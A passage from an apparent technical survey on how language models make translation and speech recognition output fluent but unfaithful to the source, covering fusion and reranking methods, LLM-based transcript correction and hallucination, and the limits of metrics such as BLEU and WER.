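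Müller and colleagues tried a channel model on this problem, reranking 50 candidates by all three scores. Out-of-domain BLEU rose only from 11.7 to 11.8 for one system and from 12.5 to 13.0 for another. They suggest that tuning the weights for the new domains, instead of on medical text, could have added another 0.5 to 1 point, and that the candidates may have been too similar. Reranking can't recover a translation about being subtle if all 50 candidates are about kidney patients. Their human ratings do not cover the reranked translations.

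Müller and colleagues had people rate translations from a related method, reconstruction, which trains the translation system so that the source can be recovered from its output. Reconstruction cut the share of fluent but inadequate translations from 35% to 29%, but it also made the translations somewhat less fluent. Of the methods rated, it improved adequacy most clearly.

### Training with the language model present

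Reranking corrects for the main model's preferences among sentences after it has learned them. Cold fusion tries to prevent the model from learning them by attaching a fixed language model from the start of training. Sriram, Jun and colleagues (2017) reasoned in *Cold Fusion* that a speech recogniser trained alone uses much of its decoder's capacity to relearn which sentences are likely, and learns this from a small, biased sample. With a language model always available, the decoder could use more of its capacity to process the audio.

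At each step t, a gate decides how much of the language model's information to let through:

g_t = σ(W[s_t; h_t] + b)

Here s_t is the decoder's internal state, h_t is a vector computed from the language model's scores, and W and b are learned. The function σ maps each result to a value between 0 and 1. The network multiplies each element of h_t by its own gate value, joins the resulting vector to s_t and predicts the next character from both. Because the gate depends on s_t, it can give the language model more weight when the audio is unclear.

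Sriram and colleagues had crowdworkers read search queries and film-script passages aloud under identical instructions, so that the two sets of recordings differed only in wording. They then trained recognisers on the queries. Without a language model, the word error rate was 14.7% on queries and 43.5% on film scripts. Cold fusion lowered these rates to 11.9% and 27.5%. A recogniser trained directly on film scripts, also without a language model, had a 17.6% error rate on film scripts, so cold fusion closed about three fifths of the gap between training on queries and training on film scripts. Deep fusion, which adds the language model after the recogniser is trained, closed about a quarter.

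Tests with a smaller decoder support the reasoning about capacity. Shrinking the decoder from 960 units to 64 raised the plain recogniser's error rate on queries from 14.7% to 34.0%, but raised cold fusion's from 11.5% to 17.4%.

Cold fusion improved adequacy in some examples, including one with a rare name. For the film-script line "greer hits the dirt hard and rolls", the plain recogniser produced "clear its the dirt card and rules", while cold fusion got every word right. In another line, a skipper "leads her to the dance floor", but cold fusion replaced "her" with "you", which is fluent but refers to the wrong person. The language model had been trained on text from both domains, so these results show how cold fusion performs when the language model suits the new material.

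The method did not carry over well to translation. When Stahlberg and colleagues reimplemented it, all four test scores were slightly below those of a system without a language model. Their own Simple Fusion drops the gate. In the PreNorm variant, the probability of the next token is

p(y_t | y_<t, x) = softmax( S(y_t) + log p_LM(y_t | y_<t) )

where y_<t stands for the tokens before it, S is the translation model's raw score and the softmax function turns the sums into probabilities that add up to one. Since the language model already supplies the likelihood of each word as text, S has to supply the rest. Stahlberg and colleagues show that it learns how much more probable the *source* becomes when the next output word is revealed. In other words, S turns into a channel model that works one word at a time. Their derivation treats the language model as if it matched the sentences in the training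 pairs, so in practice S also has to correct for the difference.

The PostNorm variant improved results more consistently, by 0.4 to 0.7 BLEU points on three language pairs and 1.8 on Xhosa to English, each with a single model. The trained translation part performed poorly on its own, with a perplexity of 114 compared with 23 for the ordinary system. Its predictions were also much more confident, so it and the language model evidently handled different parts of the task.

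For Estonian to English under PreNorm, the precision of single words rose by 1.9% and that of four-word sequences by 12.1%. Stahlberg and colleagues read this as better fluency, and the scores do not show that the gain was in adequacy. A PreNorm system also wrote a smooth Japanese sentence about a magnetic field but left out the tube axis. Training with the language model present pushes the main model to focus on the source, but the final score does not measure whether the output covers it.

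### Training against the internal language model

A more pointed approach penalises the main model during training whenever it does no better than a language model would. Miao, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *Prevent the Language Model from being Overconfident in Neural Machine Translation*, trained a small language model alongside the translation model, with some shared parameters, as a stand-in for the internal one. For each token of the correct translation they defined the margin

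Δ(t) = p_NMT(y_t | y_<t, x) − p_LM(y_t | y_<t)

where p_NMT is the translation model's probability. This margin is a difference between probabilities, unlike the margins in nats used so far. If the translation model gives the right word 0.9 and the language model gives it 0.1, the margin is 0.8 and the source has clearly contributed. If both give it 0.3, the margin is zero, and the translation model might as well not have seen the source. A small margin is not always a fault, since words like *the* often follow from the preceding words alone.

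The training loss gains an extra term for each token:

(1 − p_NMT) × (1 − Δ⁵) / 2

The first factor reduces the penalty on words that the model predicts well. With p_NMT = 0.9 and Δ = 0.8 the term is about 0.03, while with p_NMT = 0.3 and Δ = −0.1 it is 0.35. Removing the first factor lowered the score by 1.1 BLEU points on Chinese to English and eliminated nearly all of the gain.

Negative margins also exposed bad training data. One Chinese sentence, about twins with very different characters, was paired with an English question about how somebody's mother kept the peace between two very different men. More than half of the English words had negative margins because the Chinese sentence didn't help predict them. A second version of the method therefore skips sentence pairs in which more than 30% of the tokens have a negative margin (40% for English to French), since learning from such pairs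 would teach the model that it can ignore the source.

Miao and colleagues measured the margins on 100,000 Chinese-to-English training pairs and had three annotators rate the translations of 100 test sentences from 1 to 5.

| System | Tokens with negative margin | Adequacy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary translation model | not reported | 4.04 | 4.66 |
| Trained jointly with a language model | 12.45% | 4.12 | 4.86 |
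| Plus the margin penalty | 10.17% | 4.26 | 4.87 |
| Plus skipping of mismatched pairs | 10.89% | 4.41 | 4.91 |

Adequacy rose by 0.37 points from the ordinary model to the full method, and fluency rose by 0.25. Most of the fluency gain came from the joint training, and most of the adequacy gain from the margin penalty and the skipping. This is what one would hope for from a method aimed at the source, and unlike reconstruction, it did not reduce fluency. With only 100 sentences, though, the gains of 0.08 to 0.15 from individual steps may be partly due to chance.

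The share of negative margins is a poor guide to adequacy. The penalty alone lowered that share more than the full method did, but the full method had higher adequacy. A negative margin is correct for a mismatched pair. Miao and colleagues point out that the full method ignores such pairs in training, so it still gives their English side a low probability, and that these pairs were still in the sample used to measure the margins.

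BLEU also rose, by 1.50 points for Chinese to English, 1.36 for English to German and 0.63 for English to French. The language model is needed only during training, so it doesn't slow translation.

### Matching the correction to the system

For a speech recogniser moving to a new domain that has text but few recordings, subtraction is the obvious choice. The density ratio method needs the original training transcripts, while internal estimation needs only the recogniser itself. Within the training domain, the evidence for subtraction is mixed, and shallow fusion is simpler.

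A channel model suits translation when there are already several candidates to choose from and the concern is fluent output that has little to do with the source. It works best on complete sentences, and a small one may be enough. Simple Fusion and the margin penalty are options for someone training a translation system from scratch. Simple Fusion makes sense when there are few sentence pairs but much text in the output language, as with Xhosa. The margin penalty needs no additional text and leaves the running system unchanged, which makes it attractive when sentence pairs are plentiful but noisy.

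These corrections are in current use in speech recognition. The 2025 survey by Peyghan and colleagues presents the density ratio method and internal estimation as the answers to shallow fusion's bias towards the training domain, and both of the 2026 speech studies above used subtraction. Plain fusion is also still used. *Pushing the Limits of Beam Search Decoding for Transducer-based ASR models* (2025) adds the score of a language model built from counts of short token sequences to a transducer's score, without subtracting anything. It does this to steer the recogniser towards particular vocabulary, where a small, fast model is an advantage.

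Translation has moved further from the original formula. *Quit While You're Ahead* (2026) describes a standard reranking system in which an external reranker scores each candidate, so that the choice can follow translation quality more closely than model probability does. Channel models now seem rare in this role. Learned metrics have largely replaced them, and these are trained on human ratings to score a candidate against its source, instead of using Bayes' theorem.

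## Large language models in speech recognition and transcript correction

Most of the methods described so far use a weight, such as λ, to set how much a language model counts. Many recent speech systems have no such weight, because a large language model writes the transcript itself or rewrites one from another recogniser. Its bias toward likely sentences is part of its parameters, like a conventional recogniser's internal language model, but is learned from far more text. The system can still output common wording that doesn't match the recording, and developers can't correct this by lowering a single weight.

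Developers use these models in three ways. In selection, they give the model an n-best list and ask for the number of the best hypothesis. In correction, they give it the list, or only the top hypothesis, and ask it to write a new transcript. In direct decoding, they attach it to a network that turns the recording into audio features (numbers describing short stretches of sound), and the model generates the transcript from these.

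Selection has the same limits as reranking because it can only output a sentence that the recogniser proposed. Correction can produce a sentence that isn't on the recogniser's list, which may or may not be what the speaker said. Peyghan and colleagues rate the robustness of correction as low to medium and that of rescoring as medium to high.

### Selection and correction in West Frisian

In *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026) compared selection with correction for West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. They fine-tuned a recogniser on 5.5 hours of Frisian speech and kept its five best hypotheses for each test recording, the same number as in *HyPoradise* (2023), an early correction benchmark. They then asked GPT-5.1 either to pick one of the five or to write a corrected transcript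 that sounded close to the original. The table gives word error rates in percent.

| | Public test set | Unpublished sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 13.5 | 21.1 |
| Recogniser with a trigram language model | 12.1 | 19.2 |
| Best possible choice from the five | 9.6 | 18.0 |
| Correction by GPT-5.1 | 8.9 | 13.8 |

On the public set, selection by GPT-5.1 reached 12.1%, no better than a trigram model trained on 3,921 sentences. Correction did better than always choosing the best candidate from the list would have.

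One Frisian test sentence means "There were only about twenty people at the information evening". All five hypotheses had the first word wrong, replaced *mar* ("only") with a similar-sounding word, and split the compound for "information evening" in two. GPT-5.1 corrected all of these errors when it could write freely. When it had to choose one of the five hypotheses, it picked the first, which has five errors, although the third has four.

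Free correction also introduced errors. On the public set, GPT-5.1 fixed 1,751 errors, left 2,115 and made 422 new ones. It was least reliable with extra words, removing 245 and adding 115 of its own. Selection changed much less, leaving 83.7% of the sentences unchanged. These counts do not distinguish new misspellings from fluent phrases that change the meaning.

The unpublished sentences were a test for contamination, which occurs when a language model's training text includes the test sentences. In *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed*, Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues (2025) found that the Pile, a common training collection, contains the books behind 6,873 of the 11,126 evaluation sentences in LibriSpeech, the standard set of English audiobook recordings. They also trained language models with and without 82 other books containing evaluation sentences missing from the Pile. Recognisers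 built on the contaminated models gave these sentences higher probability than recognisers built on the uncontaminated ones, but their error rates hardly differed.

The risk that a model has memorised the test sentences is greater for a language with little text online, and most of the public Frisian sentences come from sources such as Wikipedia. Hao and colleagues therefore recorded 103 sentences from a storybook with no electronic edition and 100 that a native speaker wrote for the study. Correction cut errors by about a third on these, the same proportion as on the public set, so memorisation cannot explain the gain. The new set has only four speakers, all men, so it is weaker evidence of how large the gain would be for other voices.

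Correction also depends on how much of the language the model has learned. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, made the public transcripts slightly worse. After fine-tuning on Frisian, it left 97.3% of the sentences unchanged.

### Correct sentences that a corrector breaks

Without safeguards, a language model used to correct transcripts can add far more errors than it removes. In *Fewer Hallucinations, More Verification*, Fang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) simply asked DeepSeek v2 to correct transcripts and output only the result. On Mandarin recordings, the character error rate rose from 5.06% to 53.10%, mostly because the model added text.

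In the English examples of errors, the model returned an apology that it could not answer the question when given "where is the nist hotel". It also continued a passage from a novel with an invented quotation, repeatedly wrote "two" at the end of a stage direction, and returned nothing for a sentence about putting out a fire.

Fang and colleagues put the correction inside a procedure with three stages:

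1. The model first judges whether the sentence contains an error. If it finds none, the program keeps the transcript as it is.
2. For a suspect sentence, the model locates the doubtful word, gives its pronunciation, lists words that sound similar and chooses one that fits the context. In "he wanted to bread a new generation of bakers", this leads from *bread* to *breed*. If the model is not confident in the answer, it tries again, up to a set number of times.
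3. A program checks that the answer has the required format and includes every step. If not, it restores the original transcript.

The table shows the effect of adding these parts one at a time, as a percentage of the characters spoken.

| | Added characters | All character errors |
|---|---|---|
| Recogniser alone | 0.12 | 5.06 |
| Plain correction request | 38.76 | 53.10 |
| With error detection first | 2.10 | 8.19 |
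| With the step-by-step correction | 0.68 | 7.05 |
| With repeated attempts | 0.27 | 4.89 |
| With the final check | 0.20 | 4.69 |

The first stage contributes most by keeping the model from changing most sentences. The complete procedure adds and drops more characters than the recogniser alone, so its whole gain comes from having fewer wrong characters, which fell from 4.65% to 4.00%. It fully corrected 383 faulty sentences and introduced errors into 98 correct ones. The final check covers the form of the answer but doesn't compare it with the recording, so a plausible wrong word can pass.

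Giving the corrector the audio should make it less likely to introduce errors into correct transcripts. In *Text-Only LLM Correctors Break Correct Transcripts*, Kudryavtsev, Borodin and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash transcribe recordings and then correct its own drafts, with and without the audio. Without the audio, it introduced errors into 32% of the correct drafts for synthetic Russian speech, 16% for Russian audiobooks and 13% for English medical dictation. With the audio, it did so in 1% to 3%. In one medical draft, the text-only corrector changed the correct phrase "loss of hair" to "loss of hearing".

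Overall WER on the medical recordings differed by only 0.09 points between the text-only corrector and the corrector with audio. The text-only corrector removed more surplus words, many of them only spelling differences such as "post operative" for "postoperative". It also used general knowledge to correct some words, changing "forxa" to the drug name "forxiga", which the corrector with audio left wrong. These improvements offset the damage in the overall WER.

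WER can also miss a dangerous change. Another recogniser had transcribed *oxiconazole*, an antifungal drug, as "oxyconosol". The text-only corrector changed this to "oxycontin", an opioid painkiller, but the WER stayed the same because both words were wrong. When given the audio, Gemini wrote the correct name.

The two conditions differed in instructions as well as audio, so the audio may not account for the whole difference. Voxtral, a second model that seldom edits its drafts, did not consistently do less damage when it had the audio.

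Developers sometimes give the corrector a list of names to look out for, which might help protect Ms Nilsen. But *LOGIC* (2026) warns that if the corrector rewrites the whole transcript, it can insert listed names that nobody said.

### Hallucination in direct decoding

Speech researchers call the worst of these failures hallucinations. *Hallucinations in Neural Automatic Speech Recognition* (2024) defines them as fluent and coherent outputs unconnected to the input. "Nelson" for "Nilsen" is not a hallucination in this sense, because the two names sound alike. *Lost in Transcription, Found in Distribution Shift* (Atwany, Waheed and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which OpenAI's Whisper recogniser transcribed a recording of the words "ripped ocean jumper" as "Thank you."

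Atwany and colleagues tested 20 speech recognisers and had GPT-4o mini judge which outputs were hallucinations. On medical conversations, Qwen2-Audio, which generates text with a large language model, had a lower word error rate than HuBERT, which has no text-generating decoder (25.5% against 32.2%). But Qwen2-Audio hallucinated on 22.8% of the recordings, against HuBERT's 12.0%. GPT-4o mini agreed with a human rater in only about 60% of the cases checked, so small differences in these hallucination rates mean little, although the difference here is large.

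In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) examined how the decoder of such a recogniser distributes attention at each step over the audio features and the text so far. For ordinary words, the deeper layers attended more to the audio. For hallucinated words, almost all of the attention went to the text in every layer. This is the pattern one would expect from explaining away, where predictable text leads the decoder to neglect the source.

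Yan and colleagues also built an improved recogniser and tried it with larger language models. Going from 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters cut the WER on one test set from 6.58% to 4.69%, but the reported hallucination rate rose from 8.69% to 12.76%. The size of that rise is hard to interpret because they define hallucinated words as a kind of added word, yet added words of all kinds made up only 0.74% with the smallest model.

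Atwany and colleagues found that larger Whisper models mostly hallucinated less. Yan and colleagues enlarged only the language model, whereas larger Whisper models have both a larger audio encoder and a larger decoder, which may explain the difference in results.

Speech recognisers can transcribe a word correctly while relying little on its sound. In *Measuring Local Acoustic Contribution in Speech LLMs via Word-Span Counterfactual Interventions*, Sailor, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced the stretch of audio containing a word with silence and measured how far the word's probability fell. Across six recognisers, between 33% and 49% of the correctly transcribed single words kept at least half of their probability. Most of these words still appeared when the recognisers transcribed the silenced recordings.

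Filling in a missing word from context is often harmless, since the neighbouring words can determine what it must be, but it means that a correct transcript does not show that the recogniser used the audio for each word. The share of words filled in this way was unrelated to the word error rate (WER). Granite Speech 4.1 had the lowest average WER, 5.2%, but the second-highest share of such words, 43.7%.

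Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2026), in *HALAS*, had people mark hallucinations in seven recognisers' transcripts of corporate earnings calls. They found hallucinations in 21% to 44% of recordings. These rates are much higher than in ordinary use because the study chose the recordings on which the recognisers disagreed most. Ten stock phrases per recogniser, such as "thank you" and "okay", made up an average of 55% of the marked hallucinations. Some hallucinations occurred in transcripts with a WER as low as 6.25%, or one wrong word in 16.

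Barański and colleagues also tried to detect the hallucinations with a fluency score, perplexity under the language model GPT-2, but such a score can hardly detect errors that are themselves fluent. Given one transcript with a hallucination and one without, it would rank them correctly at most 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Hsu and colleagues bring back a weighted score from the original text-only language model, but only at words that seem to depend on context, such as names. They find these words by comparing the recogniser's internal states with those of the text-only model on the same text. The comparison works best for the later tokens of words that the recogniser splits into several, such as "tras" after "orches". Adding the score selectively reduced errors on names more than adding it at every word, which risks overriding clear audio with likely text.

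### Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking

The opposite approach gives the audio more influence. In *Likelihood-Constrained Acoustic Reranking for Training-Free Hallucination Mitigation in LLM-Based ASR*, Kuang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied recognisers that translate part of what the speaker said, repeat a phrase in a loop, leave out most of a recording, or carry out an instruction instead of transcribing it. The translations arise when a speaker mixes Mandarin and English and the recogniser writes everything in one language. Such a transcript can be fluent and keep the meaning but contain words the speaker didn't say.

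Their method, LCAR, changes how the recogniser picks each token and needs no further training:

1. The recogniser computes the log probability of every possible next token as usual.
2. LCAR keeps the top token and any other within 0.60 nats of it. These are the tokens with at least 54.9% of the top token's probability, since e^−0.60 = 0.549.
3. It computes a second score for how well each token matches the audio. To do this, it averages the audio features, giving more weight to those that the decoder's last four layers attend to at this step. It then passes the average through the layer that normally turns the decoder's state into token scores.
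4. It outputs whichever of the kept tokens has the highest audio score.

In an invented example, a speaker uses the English word *meeting* in a Mandarin sentence, and the recogniser gives the Chinese word for a meeting a probability of 0.45, *meeting* 0.30 and *eating* 0.05. LCAR keeps *meeting*, which is 0.41 nats below the top token, and drops *eating*, which is 2.2 nats below, however similar it sounds. The choice between the Chinese word and *meeting* then depends on the audio score, which should favour *meeting*.

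The limit also prevents LCAR from repairing some errors. If the top token has a probability above about 0.65, no other token can reach 54.9% of it, and LCAR outputs the same token as greedy search. In the earlier example, where the recogniser gives "gentlemen" a probability of 0.99 after "ladies and", LCAR would change nothing. LCAR also never overrides a decision to end the transcript, so it can prevent dropped speech only by changing an earlier token, which may alter the rest of the transcript.

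Kuang and colleagues tested four recognisers on two sets of recordings, one of synthetic speech and one drawn mainly from real conversations. They used another language model to find recordings on which each recogniser had failed, and collected 8,800 failures in all. A human annotator agreed with 93.3% of a sample of that model's decisions. Because the researchers chose recordings on which the recognisers had failed, the results do not show how often these errors happen in normal use.

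With LCAR, the detector no longer flagged between 38.8% and 57.1% of the failures, depending on the recogniser. That was 3,997 failures, or 45% of the total. Many of the new transcripts were still wrong:

| What the 3,997 transcripts became | Share |
|---|---|
| Faithful transcripts, with at most 10% of the content wrong | 28.8% |
| Transcripts with ordinary recognition errors | 52.0% |
| Still the same kind of hallucination, on closer checking | 11.8% |
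| A different kind of hallucination | 7.3% |

Only about 13% of the original 8,800 failures became faithful transcripts. The method looked better on synthetic speech, where 51.5% of the removed failures became faithful, than on the other recordings, where 17.3% did. Replacing a failure with an ordinary error may still be an improvement, since a reader is more likely to notice garbled words than a smooth translation.

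Kuang and colleagues also tested the audio score without the 0.60-nat limit on one of the recognisers. The WER on ordinary speech rose by more than 600 percentage points, or more than six extra errors per spoken word, because the recogniser kept adding words. The audio score probably fails on its own because it does not depend on the words already in the transcript. In the mixed-speech example, nothing would stop it from choosing *meeting* again at the next step.

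The detector alone would have missed most of this damage. By the detector's count, LCAR without the limit removed 46.5% of the failures on the failure recordings, not far below the 53.1% removed with the limit. Kuang and colleagues therefore needed the ordinary recordings to show that the transcripts had become useless.

Developers have to choose the limit, much as they choose λ. Kuang and colleagues picked 0.60 nats in a trial with one recogniser. A wider limit generally removed more failures, but increased errors on ordinary speech for two of the four recognisers.

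At 0.60, WER on 2,620 ordinary audiobook recordings changed by −0.032 to +0.105 points, depending on the recogniser. A developer who tested only on such recordings would have seen almost no difference between recognisers with and without LCAR, and no sign of the translated, repeated or missing speech.

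## Detecting fluent output that has lost the meaning

If a recogniser drops "the" from the eight-word sentence "the appeal was lodged by Ms Nilsen yesterday", the WER is 12.5% and the reader loses nothing. If it instead writes "Nelson" for "Nilsen", the WER is also 12.5%, but the transcript names the wrong person.

WER counts every word alike, so errors in names, which make up a small share of most text, barely change it. Different kinds of failure can also produce the same WER. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Word Error Rate*, tested eleven speech recognisers on dictated English messages. They point out that a WER of 9% on eleven sentences of similar length could mean one wrong word in every eleven, or one sentence missing from an otherwise correct text.

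Two of the recognisers, Zoom Scribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe, had almost the same word error rate on messages read aloud in a quiet room (7.4% and 7.3%). On whispered messages, Zoom Scribe's rose to 34.7% and GPT-Live-Transcribe's only to 8.8%, and almost all of the difference was missing words. One person read all the messages, so the gap may be larger or smaller for other voices.

### What BLEU counts

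BLEU can penalize a harmless change more than a harmful one. Suppose the Nilsen sentence is the reference for a translation, and one system writes "filed" where the reference has "lodged". The meaning is the same, but the changed word is in the middle of the sentence, so it breaks most of the longer word sequences. Seven of the eight single words still match, as do five of the seven pairs, three of the six triples and one of the five four-word sequences. The fourth root of the product of these proportions is 0.50, which gives a BLEU score of 50.

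"Nelson" is near the end, so it breaks fewer sequences. The proportions are 7/8, 5/7, 4/6 and 3/5, giving a BLEU of 71. Dropping "the" breaks none, so only the penalty for being a word short lowers the score, to 87. Developers compute BLEU over a whole test set rather than one sentence, but each error still affects the total according to its position.

Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn (2006), in *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*, showed how many different outputs can share one BLEU score. Their example is a machine translation about a prisoner who "appeared calm when he was taken to the American plane". Cutting it wherever two neighbouring words do not occur together in any reference leaves eight pieces. These can be put in any of 40,320 orders without lowering the score, although nearly all the results are gibberish. Words that match no reference can also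 be replaced without lowering the score, so *when* and *taken* could become *black* and *helicopters*.

The weakness also affected the ranking in a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English systems, where the entry that human judges put first came sixth on BLEU. One of its sentences said that an Iranian minister "will not attend the conference", where the reference said he would boycott it. The system that came second on BLEU left this out and wrote of his "statements to the conference". Its sentence matched more of the references' single words (27 against 24), but the two judges gave it 3 and 2 out of 5 for adequacy, while the first system's sentence got 5 and 4.

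The winning entry was unusual because English speakers, working without the Arabic, had chosen among machine translations of each phrase and edited the result. BLEU explained only 14% of the variation in adequacy among all seven systems, but 87% when this entry was excluded. Callison-Burch and colleagues still recommended BLEU for following broad changes to one system, but advised against it for "monitoring improvements that occur infrequently within a test corpus". The same objection applies to rare losses of meaning, such as wrong names.

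### Weighting words by how informative they are

An early remedy was to give more credit for matching the words that carry a text's content. Babych and Hartley (2004), in *Extending the BLEU MT Evaluation Method with Frequency Weightings*, tried two kinds of weight. The simpler one, tf.idf, is standard in document search:

weight = (1 + ln tf) × ln(N / df)

Here tf is the number of times the word occurs in the text, N is the number of texts in the collection and df is the number of those texts that contain the word. In a collection of 100 texts, a name that occurs once, in only one text, gets a weight of ln 100, or 4.6. A word such as *the*, which occurs in all of them, gets ln 1, or zero. These weights therefore penalize an output heavily for losing "Nilsen" and not at all for losing "the".

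Their other weight, the S-score, also rises when a word is more frequent in one text than in the rest of the collection. They used both weights to compute recall, the share of the reference's content that appears in the output. BLEU is based on precision, the share of the output that appears in the reference, so leaving content out lowers the score only a little.

They tested the scores on 100 French news texts from ARPA's 1994 evaluation, in which human judges rated four systems' English translations for adequacy and fluency. The table gives the correlation of each automatic score with the human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. The ranges come from using two different human translations as the reference.

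| Automatic score | Correlation with adequacy | Correlation with fluency |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.59 | 0.98 |
| Recall, unweighted | 0.67–0.70 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Recall, tf.idf weights | 0.84–0.87 | 0.84–0.88 |
| Recall, S-score weights | 0.91–0.92 | 0.75–0.80 |

On these texts, BLEU measured almost nothing but fluency. It overrated IBM's Candide, which the judges ranked second of the four systems for fluency and last for adequacy. In one sentence, Candide and Systran matched the same number of the reference's words, so both had an unweighted recall of 0.65. But Systran matched *heads* (of companies) and *confrontation*, while Candide matched *case* and *had*. With S-score weights, recall was 0.55 for Systran and 0.37 for Candide.

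With only four systems, even a correlation of 0.92 falls just short of statistical significance, and weighted recall still put Candide slightly ahead of a system that the judges rated more adequate. Babych and Hartley also suggested using the weights inside a translation system to indicate which words the translation model must provide and which ones the language model can supply.

### Speech measures that look at names or meaning

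One way recent speech research makes WER more sensitive to lost meaning is to count errors on names alone. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* (2026) defines a named entity error rate as the number of wrong or missing words in names, divided by the total number of words in names. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses a stricter entity error rate, which counts a name as correct only if every word in it is correct. If "Anna Nilsen" becomes "Anna Nelson", the first measure counts one of the two words as wrong, and the second counts the whole name as wrong. Neither measure counts names that the recogniser inserted where nobody said one.

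The other way is to measure how much the meaning has changed. To compute semantic distance, a neural network turns the correct transcript and the recogniser's output into vectors, or lists of numbers, and a program calculates how much the two vectors differ in direction. *Qualitative Evaluation of Language Model Rescoring in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Bañeras-Roux, Rouvier and colleagues, 2026) applies such measures to rescoring. A recogniser of a type common around 2022 transcribed French radio and television, and two further language models then rescored its hypotheses.

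Rescoring cut the WER from 15.45% to 13.24%, a reduction of 14.3%. It cut the semantic distance by only 9.0%, so the improvement in meaning was smaller than the WER suggested. They also computed the average distance between each correct word and the word in its place, by part of speech:

| Kind of word | Distance before rescoring | Distance after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adjectives | 5.08 | 3.41 | 33% |
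| Verbs | 6.10 | 4.20 | 31% |
| Common nouns | 3.34 | 2.57 | 23% |
| Names | 6.72 | 5.82 | 13% |
| Numbers | 2.96 | 2.62 | 11% |

Names and numbers also improved, but proportionally the least, as one would expect from a language model that is good at grammar and common phrases. These are averages, so some names may have gone from right to wrong despite the net improvement. Some recordings got worse overall, and they contained 1.23 times as many signs of spontaneous speech, such as broken-off words.

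Measures of meaning can also miss changes in meaning. Names of the same kind occur in similar contexts, so a network may place *Nilsen* and *Nelson* close together, and a measure based on their closeness may count the swap as a minor error. One measure in the French study counts a substitution as a tenth of an error if the two words' vectors are similar enough. *Voice Memory for Agentic Speech Recognition* (2026) reports that 53% to 68% of the remaining word errors, depending on the type of speech, left the meaning intact. That figure may be too high for the same reason, since it counts meaning as intact when the distance between whole sentences is small, and changing one surname may not increase that distance much.

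Sharma, Baneras-Roux and colleagues (2026) tested these measures against people's choices in *Rethinking Human-Aligned Evaluation*. They showed 119 people a correct English transcript and two machine transcripts, and asked which of the two was better. When the judges were unanimous, WER agreed with them in 75.5% of cases and the character error rate in 86.3%. The best semantic distance did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers recommend reporting the character error rate by default.

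For the Nilsen sentence, that would be a bad exchange. Turning "Nilsen" into "Nelson" changes two of 44 characters, while dropping "the" and its space removes four, so the character error rate is 4.5% for the wrong person and 9.1% for the missing article. The judges in this study also had to weigh meaning, fluency and ease of reading in a single choice, so agreeing with their choices is not the same as agreeing about adequacy.

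Large language models agree with people more often than semantic distance or WER does. On a similar set of French transcripts, *Evaluation of Automatic Speech Recognition Using Generative Large Language Models* (Bañeras-Roux, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4.1 chose the same transcript as unanimous human judges in 94% of cases. The best semantic distance did so in 90% and WER in 63%. In another 23%, WER gave both transcripts the same score.

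A language model can also judge one transcript at a time. *Towards Human-Like Interactive Speech Recognition With Agentic Correction and Semantic Evaluation* (2026) uses a model to decide whether each transcript has lost the intended meaning, and reports the share of recordings for which it has. The model is told to attend to names and ignore filler words. It compares each transcript with the correct one three times in each order, and the votes decide the result. Such judges still need checking against people. In *WAXAL* (2026), a study of African languages, Gemini's scores for preserved meaning correlated at 0.71 with those of native speakers of Akan and Amharic, over 99 transcripts.

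### How often translations are fluent and wrong

None of these measures distinguishes fluent mistakes from clumsy ones. To detect fluent mistakes automatically, *Identifying Fluently Inadequate Output in Neural and Statistical Machine Translation* (Martindale, Carpuat and colleagues, 2019) scores each translation for fluency and adequacy, and flags it if its fluency is above one threshold and its adequacy is below another.

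The fluency score came from a language model that predicts each word from the previous four. The model was trained on English text from the translation system's training data, because fluent output that had lost the meaning was expected to follow that text more than the source. The score divides each word's log probability in context by its log probability alone, which offsets the penalty on rare words, and averages the middle half of the results. The threshold was set so that 90% of human reference translations counted as fluent.

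For adequacy they compared the output with the reference by BLEU and by a measure of their own, which groups words of similar meaning into clusters and counts the clusters. If I(S) is the number for the output, I(R) for the reference and I(S∪R) for both together, the similarity is

(I(S) + I(R) − I(S∪R)) / I(S∪R)

Suppose the output has 5 clusters, the reference has 6, and the two together have 8 distinct clusters. They share 5 + 6 − 8 = 3, so the similarity is 3/8. Dividing the 3 by the reference's 6 would give the share of the reference's content that survived, and dividing it by the output's 5 would give the share of the output that the reference supports. An output counted as inadequate only if both its BLEU score and this similarity were low. The thresholds came from randomly paired translations, so a low score was about what two unrelated sentences would get.

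The test covered 36 systems that translated talks into English from Arabic, Chinese, Farsi, German, Korean and Russian. Half were neural and half were older statistical systems. For each language and type, one system was trained on general text such as film subtitles, one on a small set of talks (114,000 to 180,000 sentence pairs), and one on both.

Fluent but inadequate translations were rare, at less than 2% for every system. But they were consistently more common in neural systems than in statistical ones, and much more common in weak neural systems than in statistical systems with similarly low BLEU scores. The rates were highest for Chinese and Korean when the neural system was trained only on general text. Further training on talks lowered these rates, more for Chinese than for Korean.

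The neural system with general training translated a Chinese sentence meaning "Crow parents also teach their children these kinds of skills" as "i 'm afraid i 'm not going to have to go to bed", a very likely line in a film but unrelated to the source. The statistical system with the same training wrote "parents also teach their children the skills like this ?", which is clumsy but keeps most of the content. After further training on talks, the neural system wrote "and their parents also taught their children how to do it". Too little data had a similar effect in Farsi, where the neural system trained only on talks translated a phrase about smarter incentives as "there 's a lot of gamers".

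The 2% figure is probably too high for the kind of error they looked for, because human judges found only about 61% of the translations that passed the fluency threshold in a test to be fluent. It is far too low as an estimate of all fluent mistakes, because a translation with one wrong surname nearly matches its reference and would pass as adequate. In Müller and colleagues' study, a human rater judged 35% of a neural system's translations outside its training domain to be inadequate but at least partly fluent.

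### Why readers trust fluent mistakes

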